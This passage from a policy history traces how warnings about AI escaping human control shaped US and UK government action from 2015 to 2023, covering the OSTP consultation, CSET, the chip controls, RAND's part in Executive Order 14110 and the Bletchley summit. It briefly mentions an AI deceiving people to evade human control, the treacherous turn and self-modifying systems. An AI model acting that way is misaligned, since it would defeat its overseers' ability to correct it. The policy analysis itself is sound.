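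The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the world's largest society of AI researchers, wrote that most researchers doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence. It still called research on safer AI urgent, and it made one of the firmer requests, asking the government to consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still supervise them.

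Business groups were more dismissive. In the responses that OSTP published, the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. MIRI's concern was that a machine would pursue its programmed goal too well, and it had expressly rejected the version of the fear based on sentience. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton blamed "tech billionaires, the media, and entertainment companies" for hysteria, which suggests that the public warnings had made some specialists less willing to listen.

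Musk had asked Obama for regulation, but the organisations best able to explain the danger did not ask for it in this consultation. The officials reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation would be inadvisable for now, and they could have counted MIRI as part of that consensus.

### The answer in October

The National Science and Technology Council fairly summarized the warning about an intelligence explosion, including the fear that machines beyond human control could leave people "extinct at worst", and noted that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to it. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and that the right policies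 for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government would best prepare for speculative risks by tackling present risks to security, privacy and safety, among others, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The report stated its first judgement more confidently than its evidence justified. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. Elsewhere, the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

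The officials did adopt two measures that people worried about AI had wanted, one of which was monitoring. They recommended that the subcommittee watch for milestones towards general AI and report regularly to senior leaders, that the government follow progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone: one system handling a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, a single method replacing several specialised ones, and a breakthrough on a specific problem such as transferring skills from one task to another.

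The other was research on long-term safety. The National Science and Technology Council gave it a paragraph in the research plan, starting from the possibility that AI systems might one day rewrite their own software. It called for research on four things:

- systems that check whether their behaviour still matches the designers' goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for inferring what users value
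- values that provably survive a system's changes to itself

The paragraph is unusually easy to trace because the plan cites its sources. The plan quotes the research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter and lists the version by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark among its references on safety, along with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk. This is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that published work influenced the plan. Personal connections may also have mattered. Jason Matheny, who ran the US intelligence services' research agency and co-chaired the task force behind the plan, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. The plan lists its contributors but does not attribute individual paragraphs to them.

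In the Wired interview, in remarks that MIRI reprinted, Obama saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He also said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligence. He didn't mention a particular meeting, but his remark is the best support from anyone other than Musk for the claim that the two discussed the subject. It arguably raises Musk's private warning from 0 to 1 on the scale of effects, but it doesn't show that Musk caused the monitoring, which other people could easily have proposed.

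The warnings reached level 2 for the consultation as a whole. A new body would normally count as level 3, but the White House created the subcommittee to coordinate all federal work on AI, not just safety. The research plan called for "additional investments" in safety without naming a sum, at a time when the government spent about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. The plan survived into the Trump administration, which issued an update, the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). MIRI was pleased because it had asked for research rather than rules, and it called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable.

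### Whether the same policies were right in both cases

The claim that the same policies were right whether or not superintelligence was a danger would, if true, have spared officials from deciding who was right about it. The claim is true of many measures. Better testing of AI systems, for example, is worth having whether the danger is a biased hiring program or a machine that resists shutdown. Other measures can wait until the danger is clearer. The claim fails if some useful precaution takes years to prepare and would be wasted if the fear turned out to be false.

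Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of a loss of 200 units, which only a new public body could prevent. The body would cost 5 units and would have to start work now to be ready in time. An official who knew whether the loss was coming should create the body only if it was. One who doesn't know should compare the cost with the expected saving, which is 5% of 200, or 10 units. That is twice the cost, so the body is worth creating even though it will probably prove unnecessary. It remains worth creating as long as the chance of the loss is above 2.5%.

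The result depends on having to start building the body now. Suppose instead that officials could find out for certain whether the danger was real and still have time to build the body. They would then pay the 5 only in the one case out of twenty where they needed it, an expected cost of 0.25, and would prevent the same loss, so waiting would clearly be better. The officials' position therefore relied heavily on the recommendation on monitoring. If monitoring gave enough notice, they could reasonably postpone nearly everything else. They could not do so if the body took five years to build and the milestones gave two years' notice.

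The report gives reason to doubt that the notice would be long enough. The officials observed that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. Yet they recommended only that industry "should work with government" to keep it informed, with no duty to disclose.

HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* made a related criticism within weeks. It accepted the logic of the passage but objected to the assumption that the long-term concerns were long-term. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016), who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.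 A government cannot hire the specialists, agree the legal powers and build the tools to monitor AI this way in a few months, and it would have much less reason to do so if AI were never going to be dangerous.

### The officials' case for waiting

The best reply to the example is that nobody could have known the 5% figure. If the true chance was 0.5%, the expected saving is 1 and the body is a waste of money. Officials hear about many possible catastrophes, and a government that funded a body for each one based on an unmeasured probability would fund many useless bodies. Past AI forecasts also gave officials reason to be suspicious. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most expected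 general AI within twenty years, regardless of when they were made.

The example also assumes that the body would work. If it had only a one-in-four chance of preventing the loss, it would cost 5 and save an expected 2.5. Doubting that it would work was reasonable in 2016, because researchers could not agree on which milestones would come before general AI, let alone what a regulator should measure. A law written then might have covered the wrong systems and made the subject harder to revisit.

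Officials also had other harms to consider. The report describes a commercial program, used by some judges, that appeared to give racially biased scores for the risk of reoffending, and photo software that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. These harms had known victims, who could have lost out if officials had turned their attention to superintelligence. Slowing AI down would also have delayed its benefits. In one study of cancer diagnosis, a pathologist made errors on 3.5% of images, and combining the pathologist's judgement with an AI system's reduced this to 0.5%. Work on present problems could also help with later ones. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics adviser at an AI company, told Conn that learning to explain the decisions of current systems would make future ones easier to understand.

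These are good reasons for not regulating AI broadly in 2016, and MIRI agreed with that conclusion. They are much weaker reasons for not funding a small expert team, which would have cost very little compared with the $1.1 billion research budget and could have improved the monitoring. The officials also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. If so, their own forecast of "at least decades" deserved little trust, and they should have made at least modest preparations in case it was wrong.

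### A UN event and two British inquiries

The other official bodies that heard the warnings answered in less detail. The levels below concern only the warning that AI could escape human control.

| Occasion | Official answer to the warning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| UN event, October 2015 | A hearing, with no known commitment | 1 |
| White House consultation, 2016 | A reasoned reply, a monitoring task and research goals without a budget | 2 |
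| House of Commons committee, 2016 | A proposed commission that the government did not create | 2 |
| House of Lords committee, 2018 | An ethical principle without legal force | 2 |

Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters in New York on 14 October 2015. Georgia's mission to the UN and the UN's institute for research on crime and justice organised the event, which also dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It was a briefing, not an inquiry, so nobody had to take evidence, reach a finding or reply. The institute later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague with Dutch support, but it had begun its work on AI by the time of the event, and the centre has mostly dealt with crime, policing and terrorism. The two talks may have helped the institute attract interest, but the centre is a weak case for level 3 because it is poor evidence that governments accepted what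 Bostrom and Tegmark told them.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on robotics and AI on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. The committee's witnesses included Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute, who took the long-term danger seriously. The committee gave most of its attention to skills, testing, bias, privacy and legal liability. Like the White House, it thought it was too early for rules covering the whole field, but it wanted close scrutiny to begin at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Like the body in the worked example, the commission would have started early and had time to learn. It would have drawn up principles for AI and advised ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

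The government did not create the commission, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which took up part of the idea. The committee's proposal came earlier and may have had some influence, but the Royal Society and the British Academy had also called for a new body that June, and the Conservative Party had promised one in its election manifesto. All three were mainly concerned with the use of data. The centre therefore counts as level 3 for data ethics, but hardly counts at all for the warning about losing control.

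The House of Lords appointed a special committee on AI in 2017. It received 223 written submissions, some from researchers on existential risk, and questioned 57 witnesses. Its report of April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, concentrated on AI already in use and rejected general AI regulation for the time being. It proposed five principles for an ethical code, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This wording would cover a machine that escapes control, but it applies equally to weapons and fraud. The committee also asked the government to hold a world summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on common principles.

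The government replied to the Lords committee in June 2018, pointing to the new data ethics centre and an Office for Artificial Intelligence. Ministers had announced the centre five months before the committee reported, so the report cannot have caused it. The summit the committee had called for did not take place by the end of 2019. The committee had also criticised the Ministry of Defence for defining an autonomous weapon as one able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. The ministry answered that it had no plans to change the definition. The British government appears to have made its first clear written commitment to take the long-term risk of AGI seriously only in its National AI Strategy of 2021.

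## Institutes founded before 2020 and the people who moved into government

Some people who feared advanced AI tried a slower method than meeting a president or answering a consultation. Donors funded research institutes, the institutes hired and trained people who understood both AI and government, and some of them later took jobs drafting policy. An adviser inside government has access every working day, whereas Musk, by his own account, had an hour. But donors, institute staff and officials may each have had several reasons for supporting a policy, so the fear that led a donor to fund an institute may have had little to do with the rule a government eventually made.

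### A donor's reasons for founding CSET

The largest of these institutes was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University in Washington founded in January 2019. Its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explained why the foundation had given $55 million over five years. The foundation expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI improved, and thought the benefits and risks could depend on details nobody could yet foresee.

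The foundation agreed with Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents. It thought some of the most important dangers of advanced AI were accidents and what Danzig called emergent effects, meaning harms that arise from a whole system and can't be found in any one part. Danzig's example was the First World War, and the foundation's were an arms race and a first strike by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. The foundation argued that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such dangers much worse.

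One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students "for key roles within the policy community", so the intention to place people in government was public from the start. The foundation also worried, as MIRI had in 2016, that the centre might draw officials' attention to AI too early and lead to premature regulation.

Georgetown University's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, described the centre rather differently, promising nonpartisan analysis of what emerging technologies meant for national security. The two descriptions are compatible, but an official who read only Georgetown's would not have learned that the donor was worried about accidents with advanced AI.

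CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had worked with Bostrom and co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan. Open Philanthropy called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and in August the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million. Together with $8 million given that January, this brought its grants to CSET to about $102 million. By then, according to CSET, the centre had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Former employees were working in Congress, at the White House science office and for the National Security Council.

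### The National Security Commission on AI

Matheny was also one of 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its March 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and tighten controls on the machines that make them. It warned mainly that China could overtake the United States or use AI to strengthen authoritarian rule.

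Congress had asked the commission from the start how the country could keep a technological advantage, so the commission did not really convert a warning about machines escaping control into a warning about China. Congress also asked about the risk that military AI could make conflicts escalate, and the commission recommended that only people be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. That was the closest it came to the concerns of 2015. CSET reported that the commission had cited its research, which shows that the commission used the centre's work. Matheny's seat is weaker evidence of influence, since he was one of 15 members and no published record shows what he argued for in private.

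The commission probably affected the warning indirectly, by making competition with China the normal reason for senior officials in Washington to care about AI. An adviser who worried mainly about accidents could now get officials to listen by talking about China, but they might then act only on the part about China.

### Matheny and Buchanan in the White House

Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He held senior technology and national security posts at the National Security Council and the science office, according to a profile from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Government records released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a cyber operations specialist from CSET's founding staff, and assigned him to help write AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected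 nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and other outside bodies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the institute that employed him. The records of this arrangement don't show what either man thought about superintelligence, or whether a donor asked for anything.

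### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced controls that block American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). In *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, Ambrose (2022) reported that the controls also restricted what American citizens and permanent residents could do for chip makers in China. He named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the policy.

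Buchanan gave his account in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He had started exploring AI in about 2015, when it struck him as a bigger subject than hacking. He became convinced that computing power was decisive after Dario Amodei and other researchers published what they called scaling laws in 2020. They had found that a language model's performance improves predictably as its developers use more computation to train it. If so, a country that controls the supply of the best chips can limit what everyone else does with AI. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

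In 2021 Buchanan joined the White House with a handful of people who agreed with him, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who had also worked at CSET. Few senior officials were thinking about AI at the time, but Sullivan listened and gave the group "a lot of rope". It took them until the following autumn to get the policy through the other departments. At one meeting someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice.

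Dated documents support part of this story. A February 2020 CSET paper recommended controls on chip technology, and that September Matheny urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chip-making machines. Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. The proposal came before the policy, and some of the same people worked on both. They fit Kingdon's idea of policy entrepreneurs, since they had a solution ready when an administration wanted to act against China.

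It is less certain what would have happened without the CSET group. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that rely on American technology, and had pressed the Netherlands to block exports of the most advanced chip-making machines to China. Some further restrictions were likely under any president. The group's contribution was probably to direct those restrictions at AI chips, and to do so before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nvidia redesigned a chip to fall just below the limits in the 2022 rules, and Buchanan admits that those rules should have included the measure adopted in 2023, which accounts for a chip's performance per unit of area.

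### Whether the controls came from fear of AI or fear of China

The socialist magazine Jacobin argued in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) that people who feared an existential risk from AI in authoritarian hands had for years been "quietly pressing" the White House to be tougher on China. Longtermists believe that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) called this pressure the most serious danger of effective altruism, a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

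Jacobin's case was reasonable on the people and the dates but much weaker on the motive. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the administration had justified them by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it even considered very powerful AI. This doesn't rule out a private motive, but Buchanan was speaking in 2025, when he could easily have claimed foresight about AGI, and he instead stressed that the policy did not depend on it.

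The remaining link to the fear of losing control is the idea of buying time. A country can spend a year making its AI safer and still be ahead if its lead is three years, but not if it is three months. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Buchanan called the controls a "robustly good thing that we could do early" to buy space, alongside new institutions that could help a later government manage the technology. He told ChinaTalk about a different use for the time. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, and compared the danger of delay to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used better in 1940.

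Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it feared the pursuit of superiority would make accidents more likely, yet former CSET staff then helped carry out a policy that Sullivan described as keeping "as large a lead as possible". Supporters can argue that a secure lead makes a race less desperate, while critics can argue that cutting China off encourages it to build its own chips and makes cooperation on safety harder. ChinaTalk's interviewer pointed out that exports of chip-making equipment to China had doubled after the controls came in, so the lead may have been smaller than the policy's designers hoped. The available evidence suggests that the government acted because of rivalry with China, while this group put so much effort into chips because it believed AI would become powerful.

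The 2022 chip controls stayed in place after the administration that made them left office, though in a looser form. The Washington Examiner wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded the chip rule, but it appears to have meant a broader January 2025 rule that covered most of the world. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the 2022 controls surprised Nvidia, and its lobbyists struggled in Washington until its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began making deals directly with President Trump. Huang's access to Trump thus helped weaken a rule that advisers had spent more than a year getting through the departments.

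### RAND and the executive order of 2023

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies about AI. Section 4, on safety and security, required companies to tell the government when they trained a sufficiently large model, describe how they protected it from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require information from industry.

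The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the duty would not apply. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. A company can calculate this number before training starts, though it measures a model's size rather than its danger.

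The order's definition of the models it covered listed three dangers: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, and its inclusion is the clearest case before 2025 of that early warning appearing in an American measure with legal force.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarized the report and quoted RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, who said RAND existed to research important topics and share its findings with policy-makers. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Politico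 reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

These accounts differ about how much RAND wrote, but both sides accept that it contributed. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed, when RAND may already have been working with the White House on the text. His testimony could have matched the order because he knew what was in it. A dated RAND draft with the wording of section 4 would be conclusive, but RAND's drafts are not public.

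Even such a draft would not show whether RAND had persuaded anyone. By the autumn of 2023 many officials had seen ChatGPT and read public warnings from leading researchers, and the White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. RAND may have supplied the mechanism for a decision that the president's staff had already made. Without RAND, the president would very probably still have issued an order on AI, perhaps with a different reporting rule.

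An executive order needs only a president's signature, and another president can cancel it the same way. Cruz's letter quotes a RAND paper from April 2024 that warned of this and advised Congress to consider legislation. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had been in force for less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department had not yet completed a permanent rule for regular reports. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that national security concerns were pushing the Trump administration towards the kind of oversight it had rejected.

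### Advisers in the British government

Britain's first prominent appointment was Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. In June 2018 the government named him as an adviser to its new Office for Artificial Intelligence. Hassabis had told Musk years earlier that AI was among the threats to civilisation, and he could have told officials the same, but no published minutes show that he did. As head of a company owned by Google, he also had other matters to discuss with them. His best-documented service to the government was attending a meeting of its scientific advisory group on the coronavirus in March 2020.

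The evidence for a private warning is better in the case of James Phillips, a scientist who came to work in Downing Street after Cummings advertised for unusual people on his blog in January 2020. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team often spoke with researchers at the leading AI companies. The researchers said they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because they did not know how to control their systems and could not predict or understand some of what the systems did.

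Phillips received the warning, so his account does not share the main weakness of Musk's. He also describes several researchers rather than one founder with a project to finance. But he wrote in October 2023, after leaving government and while arguing for more oversight of AI companies, and he gave no names or dates. He also wrote that these dangers were "why" Britain was about to hold its AI Safety Summit. This claim about a different prime minister's decisions would need evidence from the people who made them.

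In June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks. Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute was one of its lead authors. Its chapter on AI urged the government to bring in more technical experts and to follow progress in the field more closely. Three months later, the government promised in its National AI Strategy to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The strategy assigned the Office for AI to coordinate work on long-term risks, including a look at the government's own technical expertise.

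The June report came out before the strategy, and the shared interest in expertise is a slight hint of influence. But a national strategy usually takes many months to write, so the report may have arrived too late to change much. Its authors could have spoken to officials earlier, and so could Phillips or the researchers he met. Nobody has published a draft or memo that shows who suggested the sentence. Rivalry with China seems to have had little to do with this passage, in contrast to the American chip controls.

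Jade Leung's career is the clearest example of the move from these institutes into government. According to the OECD's profile *Jade Leung*, she finished an Oxford doctorate on AI governance in 2019 and was the first head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's profile, also titled *Jade Leung*, says she led OpenAI's governance work before joining the British government's AI institute as chief technology officer, and lists the AI chapter of *Future Proof* among her publications. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

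Official accounts of the job mention safety but give at least as much space to the economy. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said she would help to unlock the benefits of "transformative AI", prepare for its effects and support economic growth. She gave up the full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credited her with a leading role in establishing the institute, and the minister for AI also thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and new zones for data centres. Statements about a departing colleague tend to be generous, and these do not show which decisions another adviser would have made differently. She remains an adviser on security and vice-chair of the institute.

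### The levels of effect

Each action in the table has two ratings because a government can do a lot about AI without responding to the warning that people could lose control of it.

| Action | Level for AI policy as a whole | Level for the warning about losing control | Evidence for the institutes' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security commission, 2018–21 | 3 | 2, for its advice on nuclear weapons | One commissioner, and citations of CSET |
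| US chip controls, 2022 | 4 | 0 | Earlier CSET proposals, and former staff who worked on the policy |
| US executive order, 2023 | 4, until January 2025 | 4, until January 2025 | RAND's admitted help, of disputed extent |
| Hassabis as UK adviser, 2018 | 3 | 0 | None, since he came from a company |
| AGI passage in the UK strategy, 2021 | 2 | 2 | A similar proposal three months earlier |
| Leung as UK adviser, 2025 | 3 | 3, as one of several duties | Her career |

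The chip controls get 0 in the third column because the government did not give losing control of AI as a reason for them. Buchanan's remark about buying time came later and does not show that the decision-makers shared the concern.

Of the two binding American measures, the chip controls were easier to support for someone who thought AGI was a fantasy. Such a person could still want to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese army, as members of both parties did. The reporting rule was harder to justify to someone who saw no unusual danger in large models, and it ended when the president who had made it left office. White House officials in 2016 had preferred policies that made sense whether or not superintelligence was a threat, and the same preference seems to have protected the chip controls. Because officials could support the controls without accepting the warning, the controls are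 poor evidence that anyone in power had accepted it.

### The dispute over funded advisers

Critics think the people who took this route had influence that voters could not see. In his letter to RAND, Cruz asked it to explain its role in the executive order and name everyone who had worked on it. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board. In other letters that year, which the Washington Examiner quoted, Cruz wrote that borrowed experts might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion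 site.

The suspicion about money concerns Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded. Moskovitz invested in its first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* noted that Chhabra later became the company's head of national security policy. Buchanan has disclosed that he advises it. Cruz also cited Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Matheny had given it up in December 2023, nine months before the letter.

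Parts of this case are weak. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET two years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have intended that grant to help the company. Cruz called the reporting rule part of a plan to control speech, but the order defined the models it covered in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He also left out the compute threshold, which exempted nearly every company. Open Philanthropy gave the $16 million in two gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million in the spring, for a training programme and a research fund. The other $10.5 million arrived in October, the month of the order, and some of it went to a new centre for studying China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

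Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He said the personnel law exists to bring in academics with technical knowledge, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That fits Buchanan, who was writing about AI and security before CSET opened. The donor probably did not change his mind, but it paid for a place where he could develop the argument and where Matheny could find him.

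The evidence for the charge of secrecy is mixed. The foundation published its grants and its reasons for them, and Georgetown announced the founding gift. RAND's part in the executive order became widely known only when Politico reported it, six weeks after Biden signed. Think tanks often send draft language to officials, and RAND did nothing improper by doing so. Still, a citizen who read the order in October 2023 could not have known who had proposed section 4.

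Critics have a better argument, which is that many of the available experts had the same backer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, and that one expert's endorsement should double the odds. Three independent endorsements would multiply the odds by eight and raise the estimate to 47%. If the three experts are only repeating a view from the same small circle, their endorsements count as one, and the estimate should rise to just 18%. Experts with a common funder are rarely that dependent on one another, and the foundation's grantees disagreed about China, among other things. But an official who consulted CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow could easily have overestimated how independent their advice was.

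## What turned governments towards AI risk in 2023, and what has lasted

By the autumn of 2022, eight years of warnings about losing control of AI had led to little official writing beyond a paragraph in an American research plan and a sentence in a British strategy. A year later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting 28 countries at a summit on AI safety, and President Biden had ordered companies to report their safety tests. The argument had hardly changed, but the public could now use a powerful AI product, the heads of AI companies were meeting national leaders, and researchers were signing much blunter open letters. Any of these changes could explain why governments acted.

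### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which anyone can try free of charge |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in training the largest models |
| 29 March | A British white paper proposes no new AI regulator and, for the time being, no new law |
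| 24 April | The British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 4 May | Vice-President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
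| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War |

The pause letter demanded far more than the 2015 letter had. It called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing hardware and legal liability for harm. Musk and Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. The extinction statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but proposed no measures, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

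The British government's tone changed within eight weeks. The white paper of 29 March was mostly about encouraging innovation. In the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement of 24 May, Sunak and the three chief executives said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". No 10 would not say what had changed Sunak's tone. James Phillips, the former Downing Street adviser who had heard private warnings from AI researchers, said that nothing had been done for three to four years. That is a fair description of money and staff, though it overlooks the passage on AGI in the 2021 strategy.

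### The case for the product

If ChatGPT was the cause, one would expect governments to have acted within months of its release, even without private warnings, and to have started with problems users could see. Much of the record fits this explanation. In April 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for chatbots. In May the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed to work together on generative AI. In June the European Parliament voted to add requirements for the models behind such products to a law the European Commission had proposed in 2021. These governments had different advisers and fears, and the arrival of ChatGPT is the most obvious thing they had in common.

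The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) gives the fullest official account of the British decision. It records the testimony that Matt Clifford, an investor whom Sunak appointed as his representative for the summit, gave to the House of Commons committee six days after the summit ended. When the chair asked what the government meant by safety, Clifford began with products that the committee's members had probably used. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 costing 10 to 100 times as much, and neither officials nor the makers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do. In Clifford's account, Sunak saw in the summer of 2023 that this was "the calm before the storm".

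In that answer, Clifford did not mention the pause letter, the extinction statement or the meeting with the chief executives. He had some reason to leave them out, since a government would rather present a decision as foresight than as a response to a letter or lobbying. Still, he was close to the decision and gave his account within months of it, so his account is better evidence than most of the recollections about 2015.

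He also mentioned that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, with help from a few outside contractors. There is no record of any government responding to the model during that time. Governments responded after the public had ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model. This suggests that they were reacting to what the public knew about AI rather than to what it could do. Phillips's account supports this, because the researchers who spoke to his team had access to Downing Street and a frightening story, but nothing that a minister could try.

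ChatGPT's release explains less well what governments chose to address. The Chinese rules dealt largely with political content, as one would expect from a government reacting to a machine that writes text. A person who tries a chatbot may start to worry about jobs or schoolwork, but is unlikely to conclude that humanity could die out. The British white paper was mild in tone, even though ChatGPT had been available for four months when it appeared. This is only weak evidence against ChatGPT as the explanation, because officials had probably written most of the paper before they saw GPT-4. But ministers began talking about existential threats only after someone else had raised the idea.

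### The case for the private meetings

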